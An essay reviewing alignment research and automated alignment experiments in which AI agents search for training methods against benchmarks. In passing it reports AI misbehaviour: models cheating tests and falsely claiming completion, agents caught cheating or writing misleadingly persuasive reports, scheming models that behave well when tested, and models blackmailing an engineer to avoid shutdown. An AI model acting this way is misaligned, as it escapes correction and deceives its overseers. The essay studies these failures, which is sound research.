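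Computers can check proofs about AI systems as easily as proofs about prime numbers. Leike suggests a theorem-proving engine as an example of an AI system that would be both safe and useful to alignment researchers. The hard part is stating what to prove. Wentworth says that describing in a formal language what he wants a program to do takes at least as much work as writing the program. For an AI system, someone would have to define a property such as honesty precisely enough for a computer to check it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* accepts that verification is sometimes useful, but questions whether explicitly written software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

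Researchers can study the inside of an AI model more freely than neuroscientists can study a brain. Carlsmith cites work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a model worked backwards to a false answer while its written reasoning suggested otherwise, then altered the parts involved to test their explanation. But people can misinterpret even a repeatable result. A reader of Carlsmith's essay had found two figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both, but the reader thinks the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which researchers had mistaken for reabsorption. Similarly, a signal that seems to show deception inside an AI model could be something that only tends to accompany deception.

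Conceptual research on alignment includes the early arguments for worrying about alignment and proposals for supervising AI systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can judge it, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because experiments could test it. Leike says alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. Some conceptual arguments become testable later. For example, researchers can now run experiments on deception in AI models, which earlier writers could only discuss in theory.

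### Errors that reviewers let pass

Claims about systems more capable than any yet tested depend on all the other kinds of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps estimate how likely the next generation is to be safe. They argue that the plan could make a dangerous system look safe even if the agents aren't secretly trying to sabotage the work. People are bad at judging how much they can infer about one system from a test on the previous one, so an agent that learns from their judgements will also learn their mistakes.

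Training on reviewers' approval could make this worse. Suppose an agent's results contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. Now suppose training cuts the obvious errors to 10 but increases the subtle ones to 30. The reviewers find only 12 errors, so the research looks much better, but they miss 28.

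AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for whether a model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal, and puts the word "scheming" in the file name. The model might see the name, realise what the test is for, and behave well because of it.

A reviewer could also combine sound results wrongly. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that would be half as likely if the system were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the results would look reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17%. A reviewer who didn't notice the shared assumption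 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and the field abandoned the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory. This took decades, but the delay didn't kill anyone. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

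This argument is about what could happen, and there is little evidence yet on how often reviewers would miss serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues give figures for existing models, but these mostly concern errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them.

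### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people judge fairly well. AI systems could do much of this experimental work first, including experiments on how to judge the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge such work alone, can use the system to reproduce those results. They could also train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still judge, to predict how it will do on problems that people can't judge.

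Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments with finished research projects. But they warn that good work on problems people can judge may not carry over to problems they can't, and that nobody can directly confirm whether it does. Carlsmith recognises that it could fail to carry over if a scheming AI system behaved well only while people could check its work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that they can't test.

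The reader who raised the neurotransmitter example also saw a problem with using AI systems to find missing ideas. People can usually check a report that a paper has overlooked something important, but not a report that nothing is missing. A system could therefore miss a simple idea without anyone noticing, even if all its suggestions were easy to check. Carlsmith replied that people face the same difficulty when they ask AI systems for better ways to build AI, and that companies have strong reasons to solve it there. Another reader thought the comparison was too reassuring, because companies can also judge that work by how much money it makes and can recover from their failures.

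### Whether more researchers would help

When Woods wrote her case for hope, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. She thought slow progress was to be expected from such a small field, and that it probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. But a breakthrough might also be close. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first aeroplane. His example doesn't show that pessimists in other fields are usually close to success.

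The earlier model of problems of unknown difficulty supports part of her case. If the field grew at a steady percentage rate from five people to 150 over ten years, it did about 430 researcher-years of work. Another 10,000 people would do more than twenty times as much in a single year. On the model's less optimistic setting (a = 0.5), they would have about an 80% chance of solving the problem in that year. But this assumes that a solution exists and that newcomers would be as productive per year as the early researchers.

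One of Woods's readers doubted that newcomers would be nearly as useful. Top researchers had complained that they were spending their time on newcomers instead of research, and hardly any new research agendas had appeared in five years, despite the field's growth. The reader also pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when more countries than ever could have tried different responses but most copied one another. Woods replied that 150 was unlikely to be the ideal number of researchers. She suggested that new ideas might be scarce because people had become pessimistic or too ready to defer to senior colleagues.

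Soares gives a different reason why more people might not help much. He says alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many good researchers won't finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each person with a promising vision starts in a new direction. Colleagues and support staff can perhaps double that person's speed, but another visionary won't add to it. If every direction takes 30 years, starting more of them won't produce an answer sooner.

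He calls this a crude model and recognises that directions differ in length. How much they differ matters a lot. The table gives the average wait for the first solution if every direction eventually succeeds.

| How long a direction takes | 1 direction | 4 directions | 19 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Anywhere from 20 to 40 years | 30 years | 24 years | 21 years |
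| 30 years on average, but success is equally likely at any time | 30 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 years |

Theories that people have to build step by step belong near the top of this table, and simple ideas that need little preparation belong closer to the bottom. Adding researchers should help most with the simple ideas. One of Soares's readers thought that new fields generally need 30 to 40 years to mature and couldn't think of any that had matured faster. AI systems might shorten this by thinking faster than people, but they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

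Wentworth complains that most alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on instead of the ones that matter most. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and gets some small results, so he keeps his funding and stays in the field. Over time, this fills the field with people like Bob, whether or not their work is useful. Wentworth also thinks that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds if they don't see how to start. He would recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because he finds that they more often see how to start.

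Wentworth blamed student clubs for bringing in people without enough technical knowledge, but a reader familiar with MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates. Other readers questioned whether anyone knows which problems are central, since the leading theorists disagree about it. One pointed out that larger neural networks had turned out to be very important after critics dismissed them as a shallow approach to intelligence. This reader thought research into the internal workings of AI models might be similar. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that with about ten times as much time, that research might be on track to solve the core problems.

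It can make sense to start with tractable problems even if the answer probably lies elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answer lies among the tractable problems and a 90% chance that it lies among the central ones. If it is among the tractable problems, each researcher-year spent on them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Progress on the central problems is a hundred times slower. The field should then spend about its first 4,800 researcher-years on the tractable problems, which would take 150 people 32 years but 5,000 people less than a year. If the chance that the answer lies among the tractable problems is below about 1%, everyone should start on the central ones.

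## What more alignment researchers have found, human and automated

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, based on adding up the staff of 68 organisations. That is twice as many as in 2022, and the total has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. AI companies have grown faster. OpenAI, for example, had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025.

The count misses people who do alignment research at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, including many academics. It also leaves out several Chinese groups. Its figures for well-known groups may be too low as well. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member put the number at about 18.

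A field growing 21% a year doubles its total work about every three and a half years. In the earlier model of problems of unknown difficulty, on the less optimistic setting, each doubling has a 29% chance of solving a problem the field has so far failed to solve.

This assumes that newcomers are as productive as earlier researchers, which nobody has measured. The number of alignment papers and forum posts rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, while the number of researchers probably rose less than threefold. But forum posts grew much faster than papers, and neither is a count of good ideas. People who run research teams say they have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even when they have the money to hire.

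Two experiments in 2026 give more direct evidence, because they scored AI agents and human researchers on the same problems.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small-scale version of the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. A small language model, the teacher, stood in for the human supervisor, and a model eight times larger, the student, stood in for the more capable system. The teacher labelled which of two chat replies was better, and was often wrong. The task was to train the student without any labels known to be correct. A good method would make the student better than its teacher by drawing on what the student had already learned.

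The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, for a score of 0.75. The task is therefore outcome-gradable, meaning that a fixed measurement can score any proposed solution. Each training run took less than two hours.

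Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace but shared its findings and code with the others.

The comparison favours the agents because they worked many more hours than two people could in a week. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing such methods on entirely new data.

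The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The code score was still about twice the best from a method that people had tuned. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment. That method relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

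### Nine copies of one researcher

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use tools for studying a model's internals, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without these suggestions, most soon settled on a few approaches. A common one was self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. These agents improved more slowly, and their best score was a little under 0.7.

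Copies of one model tend to try the same things, like the members of the research groups in the earlier example, so nine copies are less useful than nine independent searchers. But giving each copy a vague suggestion was enough to make them try different things, which is much easier than persuading a biologist to stop studying a popular gene. The experiment had only one team of nine in each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

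More detailed guidance made results worse. In smaller trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many were again about self-training, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Giving agents a fixed sequence of steps also lowered their scores, because they could no longer quickly test an assumption before committing to a full experiment.

### Were the winning methods simple?

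Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| What the method does | Score |
|---|---|
| Finds a signal inside the student that seems to track the truth, uses it to decide which labels to trust, then adjusts the student by trial and error until its answers don't depend on which reply comes first. Combines 16 students trained this way. | 0.93 |
| Estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, and combines its labels with the student's own guesses | 0.78 |
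| Trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups them | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher is surest of, then on all of them in smaller steps | 0.68 |
| Trusts a label less if the student learns little from it | 0.62 |

They call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, and a few of them alien. The first method in the table is not simple, but the fourth is. It trains on the labels the teacher was surest of, as did one of the methods the two researchers had tuned by hand, and differs mainly in then using the rest. It takes a sentence to explain and a few hours to test, yet it scored about three times as high as the researchers' best result from a week of work. Other researchers had been able to work on the problem since 2023.

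This looks like an easily checked idea that competent people had missed, although its score comes from the data the agents were tuning to. More complicated methods didn't always score higher. Early in the experiment, the methods became more complicated as the scores rose, but later the scores kept rising while the complexity stayed about the same. Wen and colleagues also say they understood and checked the methods in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them.

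### A trial on a production model

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the same system it uses to train its released models. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect vanished.

The trial was less damning than it sounds. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it used the second one in the table, which had scored 0.78. That method needs the student to have fairly strong preferences between the two replies, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They don't report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

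They do think the failure is typical in that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with. The comparisons of neural networks at different scales suggest that some ideas that failed on these small models might work on larger ones.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

The second experiment, in August 2026, dealt with faults that AI companies already try to remove from their products. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten of these faults and assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. The agents surveyed the published research, then proposed one training method after another for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to improve a small language model, and it could not use a more capable model to produce the training data.

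For each fault, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks to measure how far a method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improving on every benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

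| Fault | Methods tried | Share of the gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 44 | 96% |
| Saying what it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 151 | 79% |
| Giving harmful help when tricked into it | 152 | 67% |
| Treating people differently by group | 170 | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power it doesn't need | 162 | 41% |
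| Making claims a source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Hiding its uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 221 | 26% |

Chen and colleagues excluded the small share of runs in which they caught agents cheating.

The improvements carried over better than those in the first experiment. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly every case they also held up in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system talks to the model over several turns and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The audit is the cleanest of these tests, because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

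The results were probably better partly because each method had to improve several benchmarks at once. When agents worked on only one, their gains did not carry over. Even so, the blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more accurate because it leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that people already know how to describe.

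In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's attempt roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure. But Sonnet 5 chose its data to do well on that audit, which covered only the ten faults.

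### Ideas from the literature

Most of the agents' methods came from published research. Of the methods for correcting the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, 98% used one known technique, which trains a model on its own answers from times when it didn't give in. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers to others. The agents adapted these techniques, and for two faults they switched to a different approach when it worked better. But much of their success came from finding a published method that suited the problem and trying many versions of it.

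In experiments on the fault of agreeing with users, Chen and colleagues took away some of the agents' resources to see how much they mattered. Without the survey of published research, the best method closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. In another comparison, agents who couldn't see each other's results closed 17% instead of 23%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly luck.

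Two further runs accepted only methods that a language model judged to be new. On the benchmarks, these methods did as well as the others or better. In the audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the new method for agreeing with users did worse. With only two cases, it is hard to say whether agents generally stay too close to the literature, but the power-seeking result suggests that they sometimes miss a better idea by doing so.

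### Against 28 human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (the average was two and a half) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

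The researchers had one attempt each, whereas the agents saw a score, fixed mistakes and tried again about 150 times per fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the benchmarks without harming the model's other abilities. An agent whose method failed in this way could adjust it.

The number of attempts matters a great deal even if nobody learns from them. If every idea for a given fault had the same chance of being the best, whether it came from a person or an agent, the agents would still have won on all seven faults about 80% of the time, because they had 150 ideas and people had only a few. The result is therefore weak evidence that a typical idea from an agent is better than a typical idea from a person.

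One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. For deception, it shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas. The agents' best score was only 20% higher than the best human score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

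They also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. In 30 runs, agents had to start by faithfully carrying out one of the human ideas, and could then improve or abandon it. In another 30 runs on the same faults, agents chose where to start. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

People's ideas may still have helped, because the agents in both sets of runs read the same survey of human research. The result suggests that one more idea adds little once an agent has the literature and can make 150 attempts. Varied starting points did help in the first experiment, perhaps because those agents had no such survey and so had more to gain from suggestions. Nobody has tried both set-ups on the same problem.

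### Teaching a model to give advice

Human researchers came up with one of the simplest successful ideas in recent alignment research. In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this.

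They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. This worked surprisingly badly until they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its values. They then tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

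| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. They also produced the best overall score on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas mainly improved performance on similar dilemmas. In the tests, the model acts on its own and uses software tools, which it never does in the advice conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think advice works because it teaches the model why some actions are better than others.

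Anyone can understand this idea in a minute, and a company that trains language models can test it quickly. It appeared within about a year of the problem it solves. But it depended on a revision step, in which Claude compared each draft piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and rewrote the draft to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 19%, so a team that had the right idea but skipped the rewriting could reasonably have dropped it.

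### Lessons that don't carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

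The two teams used different models and documents, so both results could be right. OpenAI remains hopeful about other versions of the idea. But someone who knew only the general idea, that models learn how to behave from what they read about AI, could not have predicted which version would work.

People at Anthropic also see this as a wider problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, after both experiments with automated researchers and seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The advice examples are therefore better seen as an encouraging exception than as a sign that the general problem is solved.

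### Whether evaluation is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary says only that this could happen. The two experiments show that agents can search quickly once somebody has provided a score, but in both, people chose the problem and the data and decided what would count as success.

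A flawed score can waste this effort. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to beat by a shortcut. But they did not foresee that, on the maths problems, the most common answer would be right so often that a method could score well while ignoring the teacher. With larger models, Chen and colleagues had to devise checks to reject methods that made a model better at noticing when it was being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

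If designing the evaluation takes much of the time, the gain from faster search is limited. Suppose a team spends four weeks designing a measurement and six weeks trying methods against it. Agents that tried the methods instantly would make the project two and a half times as fast, and adding more agents would not speed it up further. Neither study reports how long people spent on each part, so the real speedup is unknown.

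Besides evaluation, slow experiments could hold agents up. The agents were able to try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour or a couple of hours to test. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that a researcher might need many such runs to see one. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than AI systems' general abilities, where feedback is easier to get. Other faults are so rare or so new that nobody has written a benchmark for them.

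Where evaluation is the bottleneck, agents may find it harder to remove than the last one. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI systems to automate experiments first, because running them takes much the same skills as other AI research. He thinks designing the measurements is often the hardest part, and groups it with conceptual research, which depends on judgement because there is no reliable signal of progress.

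AI systems don't yet seem dependable at that sort of judgement. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI agents sometimes write up their work so persuasively that an AI reviewer believes they have succeeded when they haven't. The reviewer's opinion could be surprisingly weakly related to the agent's progress. This is informal experience from April 2026, and newer models may be better. But a team that replaced a fixed score with an AI reviewer's opinion would risk selecting for persuasive reports.

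Wen and colleagues hope that progress on the weak-to-strong problem, which is outcome-gradable, will help with all the problems that are not. If agents found a method that worked in every subject, people could use it to train AI systems to judge research that has no score, even though people's own judgements were unreliable.

This runs into the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues raised, that nobody can directly confirm whether success on problems people can judge carries over to problems they can't. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers for both maths and code, so they could tell that their best method had done only half as well on code.
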